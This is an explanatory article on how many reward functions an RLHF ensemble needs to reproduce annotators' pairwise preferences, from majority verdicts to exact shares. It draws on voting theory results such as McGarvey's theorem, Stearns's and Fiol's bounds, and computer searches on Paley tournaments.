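# How Many Reward Functions It Takes to Represent a Population's Pairwise Disagreements

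## Reward functions, rankings and what an ensemble has to match

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for steering a language model toward responses that people prefer. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives each response to a prompt a number and so ranks the responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In practice, the reward function is a neural network called a reward model.

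A single reward function usually represents everybody, but people disagree more than this suggests. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) compiled figures for three public datasets in which several people judged each pair. On average, the larger side made up 63% of the annotators in one dataset, 74% in another and 84% in the third. They propose replacing the single reward function with a small set that collectively reflects the disagreement.

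How small the set of reward functions can be depends on what it has to reproduce. Much of the answer comes from voting theory. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), for instance, treats each annotator as a voter and each response as a candidate. The question then becomes how many voters it takes to produce a given set of election results, which is an old problem.

### From comparisons to scores

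Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward function r gives response a the score r(a) and response b the score r(b), the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. The annotators' choices are known and the scores are not, so training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to those choices. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over every comparison in the dataset. Each term shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

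The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. The size of the difference doesn't affect which of two responses is favored, because a has more than a 50% chance of beating b exactly when r(a) is greater than r(b). Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same winner for every pair as scores of 300, 2 and −50. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue on this basis that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order. For counting purposes, a reward function on one prompt therefore amounts to a ranking of the m responses without ties.

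Score gaps do matter once training of the language model begins. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little across the language model's initial responses improved that model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Standard training also penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point, and under that penalty the trained model's odds between two responses depend partly on the score gap. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper but still define their criterion by order alone. Including the gaps would make the criterion depend on the starting model, and as the penalty weakens, the higher-scoring response gets nearly all the probability regardless of the size of the gap. Counting rankings therefore shows which preferences a set of reward functions can express,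 but not how well each function would train a model.

### Three annotators and a cycle

The smallest case in which one reward function fails has three annotators and three responses. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) credit the underlying observation to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
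|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | c | a |
| Worst | c | a | b |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c. Annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Every individual is consistent, and yet the majority goes round in a circle. (Real annotators are less tidy: the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists preferences that drift during labelling and that become intransitive when the choices are complex. The theory idealises each person as one fixed ranking.)

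Four definitions are easiest to read off this example.

- The share p(a,b) is the fraction of annotators who prefer a to b. Here p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) all equal 2/3, and the reverse shares equal 1/3.
- The majority pattern is the record of which response wins each pair: a over b, b over c, c over a. A pattern without ties is a tournament, as if every response had played every other one once.
- The margin of a pair is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. Two against one gives a margin of 1 on each of the three pairs.
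- An ensemble is a set of k reward functions with non-negative weights that sum to one. Its own share for a over b is the total weight of the members that score a higher.

A single reward function with this majority pattern would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which no numbers satisfy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem that applies to such cases. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training produces a reward function that ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share a response wins against a randomly drawn opponent. Two thirds of annotators prefer a to b and one third prefer a to c, so a has a Borda score of 1/2, as do b and c. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the three responses therefore get identical rewards and the model predicts an even split on every pair, though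 the annotators split two to one. Breaking the tie helps little, because any ranking agrees with only one or two of the three majority verdicts in such a cycle, as *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) points out.

Three reward functions are enough if each copies one annotator and has a weight of 1/3. Two are too few. If their weights differ, the majority pattern is the heavier function's ranking, which cannot be a cycle. If their weights are equal, every pair on which they disagree is a tie, and the cycle contains no ties.

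Elkind and colleagues cite several empirical studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. These studies are only weak evidence about annotators judging machine-written text, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Even when a population has no cycles, a single reward function can still fail to represent it if the function must reproduce more than the winner of each pairwise comparison.

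### Four targets

Now suppose there are five annotators. Two rank the responses a-b-c, and the other three rank them c-b-a, a-c-b and b-c-a, one each. The group prefers a to b, b to c, and a to c, each by three to two. How many reward functions does it take to represent these disagreements?

If an ensemble only has to match the majority verdict on each pair, one reward function is enough, since the ranking a-b-c gets all three right. This is the least demanding target, and a common one. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting anything, and discard the split as noise.

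A stricter target is the margin of each majority. All three margins here are 1, and a single voter with the ranking a-b-c also produces a margin of 1 on every pair, so one reward function still passes, partly by luck. A single ranking gives every pair the same margin however many votes it counts for, so one reward function would have failed if one pair had gone four to one while the others stayed at three to two.

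That lone voter also shows why margins are less informative than shares. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) gives the example of a margin of 2, which could come from a vote of two to nil or four to two. Margins determine the shares only if the number of voters is also known. A single reward function cannot match the exact share on each side, 3/5 in this case, because its shares are always 0 or 1. Two reward functions can match all three shares exactly if one ranks a-b-c with a weight of 3/5 and the other ranks the reverse, c-b-a, with a weight of 2/5.

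But that ensemble omits two of the annotators' four different rankings. One annotator in five likes b best, yet neither reward function ranks b first. The most demanding target is to reproduce every annotator's ranking, which takes four reward functions, one for each different ranking.

| What has to match | Reward functions for the three-annotator cycle | Reward functions for the five annotators |
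|---|---|---|
| Who wins each pair | 3 | 1 |
| The margin on each pair | 3 | 1 |
| The exact share on each side | 3 | 2 |
| Each person's ranking | 3 | 4 |

In the cycle, the four targets happen to give the same count, but they differ in how much freedom they leave in choosing the weights. Any three weights below one half on the three annotators' rankings preserve the majority verdicts. For example, weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give majorities of 65%, 75% and 60%. Matching the exact shares requires equal weights on those three rankings and no weight on any other. The three shares of 2/3 add up to 2, so the rankings must agree with two of the three verdicts on a weighted average. No ranking agrees with more than two, and only the annotators' own rankings agree with two.

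Voting theorists sort election rules in much the same way, following a classification that Peter Fishburn published in 1977. According to *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016), some rules need only the majority pattern, others need the weighted version of it, and a third kind needs the individual rankings. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, belongs to the third kind because it depends on who is first on every ballot. Ding and colleagues note that margins alone do not determine the winner of ordinary plurality voting, so it belongs there too. A developer who wants to know which response most people would pick first from a list therefore cannot rely on an ensemble that matches only the pairs.

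An intermediate goal between matching the majority verdicts and matching the exact shares is to match the shares approximately. Halpern and colleagues (2025) use the term "pairwise calibration" for when an ensemble's shares equal the annotators' shares, and they measure departures from it by the squared error averaged over pairs.

### Why the number should be small

Giving every annotator a personal reward function, so that k equals n, meets all four targets. The objections are mostly practical. Under the training procedure of Halpern and colleagues, each extra member requires another round of fine-tuning, so training time grows in proportion to k. Each member also yields its own version of the language model. A developer can show users a slate of answers from all the versions, let each user choose a version, or draw one at random according to the weights, and all three uses require storing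 the whole collection and querying it efficiently. A larger ensemble also needs more comparison data before its fit to the sample can be expected to carry over to the wider population.

The same paper also makes a normative argument for a limited set of viewpoints, because a model tailored to each individual may reinforce that person's biases and create echo chambers. It also raises the concern that an ensemble can match the population's shares overall while one of its members reflects views that most annotators would reject. A small k helps because somebody can read what each of eight reward functions ranks highest and object to one of them, which is hardly feasible with thousands.

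### Separate members or a shared basis

In this literature, "a few reward functions" can mean an ensemble or a shared basis, and the two meanings lead to different counts. Each reward function in an ensemble ranks the responses by itself, and its weight is the portion of the population it represents. In a shared basis, everyone shares d reward functions, and person i's score for a response is w₁r₁ + … + w_d r_d, with weights w specific to i. LoRe (short for "low-rank reward modeling") uses a shared basis. Bose and colleagues learn the basis from many users together and then freeze it. A new user then needs only a set of d weights, which they estimate from a handful of that user's comparisons.

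A small basis can generate many rankings. In the cycle example, two basis functions can reproduce the rankings of all three annotators, whom no two-member ensemble could represent. One basis function scores a, b and c as 1, 0 and −1, and the other scores them as 0, 1 and −1. Weights of (2, 1) give scores of 2, 1 and −3, which produce annotator 1's ranking, a-b-c. Weights of (−3, 2) give −3, 2 and 1, which produce annotator 2's ranking, b-c-a. Weights of (1, −3) give 1, −3 and 2, which produce annotator 3's ranking, c-a-b.

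This works only if weights can be negative. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so two basis functions cannot produce the cycle. As weight moves from one function to the other, each pair of responses changes order at most once. An annotator whose weights lie between those of two others must therefore agree with them on every pair they order the same way. But any two of the three annotators agree on some pair where the third disagrees, so none of the three can have weights between those of the other two.

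Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, drop the restriction and allow negative weights, so a single basis function can represent two people with opposite tastes. They tested the difference on 60 synthetic users whose preferences they had specified. With one basis function, LoRe predicted held-out choices 51% of the time, about chance, while the version with signed weights reached 89%. LoRe caught up with two basis functions, as expected, because the second can be the negative of the first.

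Although a basis of two has fewer reward functions than an ensemble of three, it also needs a separate set of weights for each of the n people. Fitting those weights requires a record of which annotator made which choice, whereas the ensembles of Halpern and colleagues need only the share of people who prefer each option in a pair. The two sizes also aren't directly comparable, because k is the number of distinct viewpoints and d is the number of directions in which tastes can vary.

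## Reproducing every majority verdict: how the number grows with the number of responses

An ensemble that only has to pick the winner of each pair needs three reward functions for the three-annotator cycle. When a prompt has more responses, the majority pattern can contain many overlapping cycles, and three may not be enough. A large enough ensemble can match any pattern, and by 1964 voting theorists knew roughly how large it has to be. Their results assume each voter has one vote, which corresponds to an ensemble whose members have equal weight.

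### Two rankings for each verdict

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proves that majority voting among people with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of verdicts. The proof settles one pair at a time. Suppose a prompt has four responses and a must beat b. Add one reward function that ranks them a-b-c-d and another that ranks them d-c-a-b.

| Pair | Winner under a-b-c-d | Winner under d-c-a-b | Net effect |
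|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | a | a leads by 2 |
| a and c | a | c | none |
| a and d | a | d | none |
| b and c | b | c | none |
| b and d | b | d | none |
| c and d | c | d | none |

With more responses, one ranking starts with a and then b and lists the rest in any order, while its partner lists the rest in reverse order and ends with a and then b. Every other pair of responses gets two rankings built the same way, with that pair's winner in the place of a, except that tied pairs get none. Each set of two rankings leaves all the other pairs level, so every winner ends up ahead by exactly 2. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs among m responses, so this method uses at most m(m−1) rankings, which is 12 for four responses and 9,900 for 100.

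The recipe uses more rankings than it needs. On the three-annotator cycle, it gives a-b-c and c-a-b for the verdict a over b, b-c-a and a-b-c for b over c, and c-a-b and b-c-a for c over a. These six rankings are the three annotators' own rankings, twice each. The majorities also become very narrow as m grows (4,951 votes to 4,949 with 100 responses). Alon studied in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* the separate problem of how large they can be.

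The theorem doesn't depend on this recipe. Nehring and Pivato (2010), in *Incoherent majorities*, derive it from the facts that every ranking has a reverse and that swapping two neighbours in a ranking affects no other pair. Their argument is geometric, but it has a counterpart in terms of votes. If every possible ranking has the same weight, each ranking cancels its reverse, so every pair is tied. Moving a little weight from a ranking with b immediately above a to the same ranking with a and b swapped breaks their tie in favour of a and affects no other pair. One such move for each pair can produce any pattern of majority verdicts.

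### Fewer voters for the same pattern

In 1959 Richard Stearns showed that m+2 reward functions are enough when the number of responses, m, is even, and m+1 when it is odd, down from m(m−1). De Baets and De Santis (2024), in *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners*, apply his method to a pattern on eight candidates. The result uses ten voters, and every contest ends six votes to four.

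Any one of the ten voters can be removed, and each winner will still have at least five of the nine remaining votes. The same is true whenever an even number of voters produces a pattern without ties. Every margin is then even and nonzero, so it is at least 2, and removing one voter still leaves the winner ahead. The smallest number of voters for a tie-free pattern is therefore always odd. Fiol (2012), in *A Note on the Voting Problem*, uses this fact to lower Stearns's figures by one when there are no ties, to m+1 for even m and m for odd m.

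Adding two voters, one with any ranking and one with its reverse, never changes a majority verdict, because each pair of responses gains one vote on each side and every margin stays the same. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out, five voters, seven voters and so on can therefore also produce any pattern that three can. Adding a single ranking can change the pattern, because it turns a margin of 1 into a tie wherever it favours the loser. Adding a ranking and its reverse does change the vote shares, so a majority of two in three becomes three in five, then four in seven.

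Fiol's improvement on Stearns builds the pattern of majority verdicts by adding two responses and two voters at a time. Suppose an odd number r of voters already gives the right verdicts on some of the responses. The next step adds two responses, a and b, where a must beat b.

1. Have (r+1)/2 of the existing voters put b at the top of their rankings and a at the bottom, and have the other (r−1)/2 do the opposite. For the moment, b beats every other response by one vote and a loses to every other response by one vote.
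2. Add a voter with this ranking: the responses that should beat both a and b, then a, then those that should beat only b, then b, then those that should lose to both, and finally those that should beat only a.
3. Add another voter who ranks the old responses in exactly the reverse order, with a placed just after the responses that should beat only a, and b at the very end.

The two added voters cancel each other out on every pair of old responses. On a pair that involves a or b, they both vote against the provisional verdict if it is wrong, which overturns its margin of one. If it is right, they vote opposite ways and the verdict doesn't change.

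The process can start from a group of responses without any cycles, since one ranking reproduces all the verdicts within it. Every tie-free pattern contains such a group with at least ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 responses, where the brackets mean rounding down. Repeatedly picking the response with the most wins among those remaining, then keeping only the responses it beats, produces this group. Each pick beats at least half of the others, so from 100 responses at least 50 remain, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. That allows seven picks, each of which beats all the later ones.

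Starting from this group, Fiol's method needs m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ voters, or one more if m and ⌊log₂ m⌋ are both even or both odd. For 100 responses, ⌊log₂ m⌋ is 6, and both numbers are even, so the method needs the extra voter. One voter covers six of the seven responses in the group, and the remaining 94 responses require 94 more, for a total of 95.

### Settling many pairs at once

At 100 responses, Fiol's bound is only six voters lower than Stearns's, and the gap grows very slowly after that. A larger reduction requires two voters to settle many pairs of responses together. Erdös and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (1964), call two such voters a couple.

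McGarvey's recipe uses two rankings for each pair of responses. But the rankings a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c both place a and b above c and d, and they cancel on a against b and on c against d. These two rankings settle four pairs, which would take eight rankings under McGarvey's recipe. More generally, if every response in group A beats every response in group B, two rankings can settle all the pairs between the groups. Both rank A above B, and the second reverses the order within each group.

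The same two voters can handle several separate blocks of this kind. Suppose every response in group A beats every response in group B, and every response in group C beats every response in group D. One voter ranks the groups A, B, C, D. The other ranks them C, D, A, B and reverses the order within each group. Both voters prefer A to B and C to D, and their votes cancel on every other pair of responses.

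Erdös and Moser prove that any pattern with enough responses must contain large blocks. They choose the couple that settles the most pairs, remove those pairs, and repeat with the rest. With m responses there are roughly m²/2 pairs, and the first couple can settle a number of them proportional to m log m. Later couples settle fewer because the remaining pairs are sparser, but the total number of couples stays below a constant times m/log m.

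This result describes growth and isn't much use at realistic sizes. The main stage of the proof allows for about 65,000 × m/log m couples, and the argument applies only once m passes some unspecified size, so 95 is the better guarantee for 100 responses. Fiol also notes that the method, unlike those of McGarvey and Stearns, does not give an explicit set of voters.

### Why the number has to grow

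No construction can improve on the m/log m rate, as a simple count shows. Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, credits the observation to Stearns. There are m! possible rankings of m responses, so k voters can fill in their ballots in (m!)^k ways. Each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs has two possible winners, so there are 2^(m(m−1)/2) tie-free patterns. A given set of ballots produces only one pattern. For k voters to be able to produce every pattern, it must therefore be true that

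(m!)^k ≥ 2^(m(m−1)/2)

Taking logarithms shows that k must be at least m(m−1)/2 divided by log₂(m!). For large m, log₂(m!) is close to m log₂ m, so the bound grows like m/(2 log₂ m). Erdös and Moser's upper bound grows at the same rate, apart from the constant. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) quotes Stearns's lower bound as 0.55·m/log m, with a natural logarithm. Its constant is higher because it covers patterns with ties, where each pair has three possible outcomes instead of two.

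With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs and therefore 2^4950 tie-free patterns. Each voter can rank the responses in 100! ways, which is about 2^525. Nine voters can therefore submit about 2^4723 combinations of rankings, too few to produce every pattern. Ten voters can submit about 2^5248, so the count doesn't rule out ten. But the minimum number of voters for a tie-free pattern is always odd, so some pattern needs at least 11.

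A more careful count barely changes this. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan count only patterns in which every response wins about half of its contests, and show that nine voters are already too few to reproduce every pattern on 90 responses. But their method doesn't rule out 11 voters until there are 118 responses, so the bounds for 100 responses remain 11 and 95.

| Responses | McGarvey's recipe | Stearns (no ties) | Fiol | Minimum from counting |
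|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 380 | 21 | 17 | 5 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 101 | 95 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,001 | 991 | 59 |

The first three numerical columns give numbers of voters that always suffice. With fewer voters than the number in the last column, some pattern can't be reproduced. The gap between these bounds is wide because counting ballots doesn't identify a hard pattern, and the constructions don't use any regularity in a pattern. For small m, computer searches can close the gap. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that the worst case is exactly five voters for eight responses and still five for 12, for which Fiol's formula gives an upper bound of nine.

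Giving the reward functions unequal weights may reduce the number slightly. If two of five voters have the same ranking, for example, four reward functions with weights of 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 give the same majority verdicts. The minimum no longer has to be odd, so the bound of 11 for 100 responses drops back to ten. Nine are still too few. Weights affect the verdicts only by determining which groups of reward functions hold more than half of the total weight, and with nine reward functions there are fewer than 2^81 possibilities. Multiplying 2^4723 by 2^81 gives 2^4804, which is still far less than 2^4950. The growth rate remains m/log m for the same reason.

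### Many prompts

A reward model has to score responses to thousands of prompts. This doesn't require a larger ensemble, provided each reward function can give any score to any response. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward function's ranking of the responses to one prompt doesn't constrain its ranking of the responses to another.

If three rankings reproduce the verdicts on a cooking question and three others reproduce those on a tax question, three reward functions can cover both, each using a different cooking ranking and a different tax ranking. If the tax question needs five rankings, adding a ranking and its reverse to the three cooking rankings makes the counts equal. This padding always works for tie-free patterns because their minimum numbers are odd, so any two differ by an even number. The number of reward functions a dataset needs is therefore the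 largest number that any one of its prompts needs. Bachmeier and colleagues use the same padding to combine separate parts of a single pattern.

With two responses per prompt, one reward function can reproduce every majority verdict by scoring the winner 1 and the loser 0 on each prompt. No cycle is possible because a cycle takes at least three responses. This holds for any number of prompts, even if annotators split 51 to 49 on every one. Data in this form therefore can't show that a population needs more than one reward function for its majority verdicts. Evidence for a second one has to come from the size of the split or from individual annotators' choices.

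The argument depends on reward functions being free to score each prompt separately. Reward functions that depend only on length, for example, each favour either longer or shorter responses on every prompt. Any weighted majority of them has the same preference for length on every prompt, so if most annotators prefer the longer answer to one question and the shorter answer to another, no ensemble of these functions can match both verdicts, whatever its size. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they also have to score responses to prompts outside the training data, and an ensemble that reproduces every verdict in a dataset may still get new ones wrong.

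### The worst case and actual people

This section bounds the number of reward functions needed to reproduce the hardest pattern of majority verdicts on m responses, meaning the pattern whose smallest ensemble is largest. A particular group of annotators may need far fewer, and never needs more than one per annotator if each annotator ranks the responses consistently. For example, seven such annotators who judge 100 responses can't produce a pattern that requires 11 reward functions. This cap matters because m has no practical limit, and m/log m grows with it.

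Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan note that, for any fixed number of voters, almost every pattern of majority verdicts is impossible to produce once there are enough responses. With 100 responses, for example, nine equally weighted voters can produce fewer than one in 2^227 of the tie-free patterns. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, a small ensemble would almost certainly fail to reproduce the resulting pattern.

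Real majority verdicts are usually more orderly than that, as the studies of cycles in elections suggest. Bachmeier and colleagues tested this on PrefLib, a public library of preference data on subjects such as films, sushi, Formula 1 races and elections. The original groups ranged from 4 to 44,000 voters. Of the 354 tie-free majority patterns in the library, 294 contained no cycles, so a single ranking reproduces each of them. Another 58 needed three voters. Of the two largest patterns, the one with 240 alternatives needed five voters, whereas a counting argument shows that the worst pattern of that size needs at least 19. The program did not find the number needed for the other, which had 242 alternatives, within a day.

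These results suggest that a handful of reward functions can often reproduce a real majority pattern, even when the worst case requires many more. Like the election studies, they are weaker evidence about machine-written text. Annotator data may also contain more cycles than the preferences of the population sampled. If only three or four people judge each pair, chance often determines the majority when opinion is closely split, and the resulting errors can create cycles that a larger sample would remove.

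The number can be computed for a particular dataset, though not always quickly. Brandt and Frank (2026), in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete*, proved that even deciding whether three voters can produce a given tie-free pattern is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of three rankings is easy, but no known method finds such a set efficiently for every pattern, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding the smallest number of voters is at least as hard. Many cases are still manageable in practice. Bachmeier and colleagues translated the problem into a logical formula and gave it to a general-purpose solver, which took an average of 12.5 seconds to decide whether three voters could produce a random pattern on 100 alternatives.

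## What three or five reward functions can express

For any fixed number of reward functions, there is some majority pattern they can't produce once a prompt has enough responses. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan write N(k) for the smallest number of responses at which there is a tie-free pattern that k voters, with one vote each, can't produce. N(1) is 3 because a single voter can't produce a cycle, and the shortest cycle has three responses. Even numbers of voters add no new tie-free patterns, so the next cases are three and five voters. N(3) is 8, and N(5) is between 13 and 22.

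Suppose reward functions are free to score each prompt separately and no pair of responses is tied. Three reward functions can then reproduce every majority verdict across a whole dataset if no prompt has more than seven responses, and five can if no prompt has more than 12.

### Three voters fail at eight responses

Shepardson and Tovey (2009) found a pattern on eight responses that three rankings can't produce. *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations* (Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger, 2013) showed by computer that three rankings can produce every pattern on seven responses. Together, the two results give N(3) = 8.

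Three rankings cannot produce the eight-response pattern by majority vote. The pattern contains a set of 20 verdicts, described in the companion paper by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, and no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them. Three rankings can therefore supply at most 39 agreeing votes, but the 20 verdicts need at least 40, two for each.

Eight responses form 28 pairs, so the 20 verdicts leave eight pairs free. These can be filled in 2^8 = 256 ways, and three reward functions can't express any of the resulting patterns, for the same reason. Many of the patterns are identical once the responses are renamed, which leaves 96 distinct ones. Bachmeier and colleagues confirmed that, of the 6,880 distinct patterns on eight responses, these 96 (about 1.4%) are the only ones three reward functions can't express.

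The proportion grows quickly from there. Of the 903,753,248 different patterns on 11 responses, 521,128,000 need more than three voters, which is 58%.

Unequal weights don't help an ensemble of three, because either any two members still outvote the third or one member decides every pair. They do make a difference with five members. If one member has a weight of 3/7 and the other four have 1/7 each, the first wins every pair unless all four others disagree with it, a rule that five equal votes can't produce. The limits on N(5) therefore apply to five equally weighted reward functions, and five unequally weighted ones may be able to represent some patterns that those can't.

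### Five voters are enough for 12 responses

The lower bound on N(5) comes from checking every small pattern. Three voters can't produce 521 million of the patterns on 11 responses, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found five rankings that produce each of these. Twelve responses have about 154 billion patterns, too many to check one by one, so they built on the 11-response results.

Every 12-response pattern is an 11-response pattern with one response added. The added response either wins or loses against each of the other 11, so each 11-response pattern has 2^11 = 2,048 extensions. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan took five rankings that produce an 11-response pattern, tried the twelfth response in every position in each ranking, and recorded which combinations of wins and losses resulted. They repeated this with other sets of five rankings for the same pattern. For 99.5% of the 11-response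 patterns, this covered all 2,048 extensions. About one extension in 200,000 needed a separate search, and all of those searches succeeded. The computation took the equivalent of about 2,600 hours on one laptop core.

Reversing all five rankings reverses every verdict, so finding five rankings for a pattern also settled the pattern with every verdict reversed, which cut the work roughly in half.

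### Building a balanced pattern

The upper bound comes from patterns in which no response stands out. The best-known of these patterns are the Paley tournaments, and the one on seven responses is small enough to write out.

The responses, numbered from 0 to 6, sit in a circle, and each beats the ones 1, 2 and 4 places further round. These distances come from squaring the numbers from 1 to 6 and dividing by 7, which leaves remainders of 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1.

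| Response | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 5 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 0, 2, 6 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |

The rule is consistent because going 1 place one way round is the same as going 6 places the other way, as with 2 and 5 and with 4 and 3, and only one distance in each pair is on the list. The same method works for any prime number of responses that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 11, 19, 23, 31 or 43.

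Every response here has three wins and three losses, and any two responses both beat exactly one other response. For instance, 2 is the only response that both 0 and 1 beat. With 23 responses, each one beats 11 others, and any two both beat the same five. Mathematicians call a pattern with both properties doubly regular.

Alon, Brightwell and colleagues (2006), in *Dominating sets in k-majority tournaments*, give three rankings that produce the seven-response pattern. In the numbering used here, from best to worst, they are:

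- 1-2-3-4-5-6-0
- 5-0-2-4-6-1-3
- 6-3-0-4-1-5-2

Response 0 comes last in the first ranking, for example, but it beats 1, 2 and 4 because the other two rankings both place it above them. All 21 majorities are two to one. If three annotators had these rankings, a single Bradley–Terry reward model would give all seven responses the same score, as it does for the three-response cycle.

### Slack

Each of the three rankings agrees with 14 of the 21 verdicts, the most any ranking can. Three rankings can therefore give at most 42 agreements, which is exactly the number required for two of them to agree with each verdict.

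Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan call the difference between these two totals the slack. For k voters (with k odd), it is

slack = k × (the most verdicts one ranking can match) − (k+1)/2 × (the number of pairs)

If the slack is negative, k voters can't produce the pattern. On the 11-response Paley tournament, the best ranking matches 35 of 55 verdicts, so the slack for three voters is 3 × 35 − 2 × 55 = −5. The pattern therefore needs at least five voters.

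Balanced patterns are hard to represent because every ranking contradicts many of the verdicts, and the other voters have to outvote it on those pairs. In a lopsided pattern, a ranking that starts with the most frequent winners gets most pairs right, but a balanced pattern has no frequent winners to put first. On the 23-response Paley tournament, the best ranking matches only 161 of the 253 verdicts, or 64%. Five voters have to match at least 60% on average, since each verdict needs three of the five votes.

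| Responses in the Paley tournament | Pairs | Most verdicts one ranking matches | Slack for five voters | Can five voters produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 7 | Yes |
| 11 | 55 | 35 | 10 | Yes |
| 19 | 171 | 107 | 22 | Yes |
| 23 | 253 | 161 | 46 | No |
| 31 | 465 | 285 | 30 | No |
| 43 | 903 | 543 | 6 | No |
| 47 | 1,081 | 658 | 47 | Unknown |

All the slacks in the table are positive, but some of the patterns are still impossible. Positive slack means only that five rankings could supply enough agreements in total. Those agreements must also be spread so that every pair gets at least three.

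A small slack can still lead to a proof. With 43 responses, five voters need 3 × 903 = 2,709 agreements and can supply at most 5 × 543 = 2,715, so together they can fall short of the maximum by at most 6. At most three voters can therefore fall short by two or more, and at least two must be within one agreement of 543.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan then look at the cycles of three responses. Any ranking contradicts one or two of the three verdicts in such a cycle. At most two of the five voters can oppose each verdict, so there can be at most six contradictions in total. Each voter accounts for at least one, so at most one voter can contradict two verdicts in the same cycle. Two near-maximal rankings that both contradict two verdicts in the same cycle therefore can't belong to the same set of five.

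A computer search of the more than 1.6 billion rankings within one verdict of the maximum found no two that avoid a clash, so five voters can't produce the pattern. The argument depends on the slack being only 6, which is something of an accident of the number 43. With 23 responses the slack is 46, and far too many rankings remain possible.

### The limit drops to 22 responses

Bachmeier and colleagues tried the 23-response Paley tournament with a general-purpose logic solver, which ran for a total of six weeks without finding an answer. The same program averaged 19 seconds on random patterns of that size. A random pattern usually has many sets of five rankings that produce it, and the solver needs to find only one. If none exists, it has to rule out every possibility.

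Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan wrote a search program specifically for this problem. It starts with five of the 23 responses and lists every way five voters could rank them that gives the right majorities. Ignoring which voter is which, there are 8,031 ways, and the symmetry of the Paley tournament means only 2,591 need checking. The program then inserts the other 18 responses into all five rankings one at a time, always choosing the response with the fewest permissible placements left. It abandons a branch as soon as some response has none. After about 11 billion steps and 34 hours of processor time on a laptop, the program had abandoned every branch.

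Five voters also cannot produce any of the 36 other doubly regular patterns on 23 responses. Of these, 32 have no symmetry, so balance seems to matter more than symmetry. Balance alone doesn't make a pattern impossible for five voters, though, because they can produce both doubly regular patterns on 19 responses.

The current record is 22 responses. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found eight patterns of this size by removing one response from some of these 23-response patterns, and a ninth by reversing one verdict in one of the eight. In all eight, half of the responses win 10 contests and half win 11. The most symmetric one consists of two copies of the 11-response Paley tournament, with a regular arrangement of verdicts between them.

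The true value of N(5) may be lower than 22. In the first version of their paper, they conjectured that it was 23, but their later examples refuted that. They have since tested several families of 21-response patterns, mostly close relatives of the doubly regular ones, and found five rankings that represent each pattern they settled. But those families contain only a few thousand of the roughly 3 × 10^43 patterns on 21 responses.

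The failures are also narrow. Reversing any one verdict in the 23-response Paley tournament gives a pattern that five voters can produce. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan had to check only one reversal, because the tournament's symmetry makes all 253 verdicts interchangeable. Five reward functions can therefore reproduce 252 of the 253 verdicts, and a developer can choose which one to get wrong. Whether that counts as failure depends on how much a single pair matters. If the majority on that pair was 51 to 49, the error may be within the noise of the data.

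### What the machine-checked proofs certify

A search may find nothing only because the program has a bug, so for the 23-response Paley tournament and two of the 22-response patterns, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan produced proofs that separate software could check.

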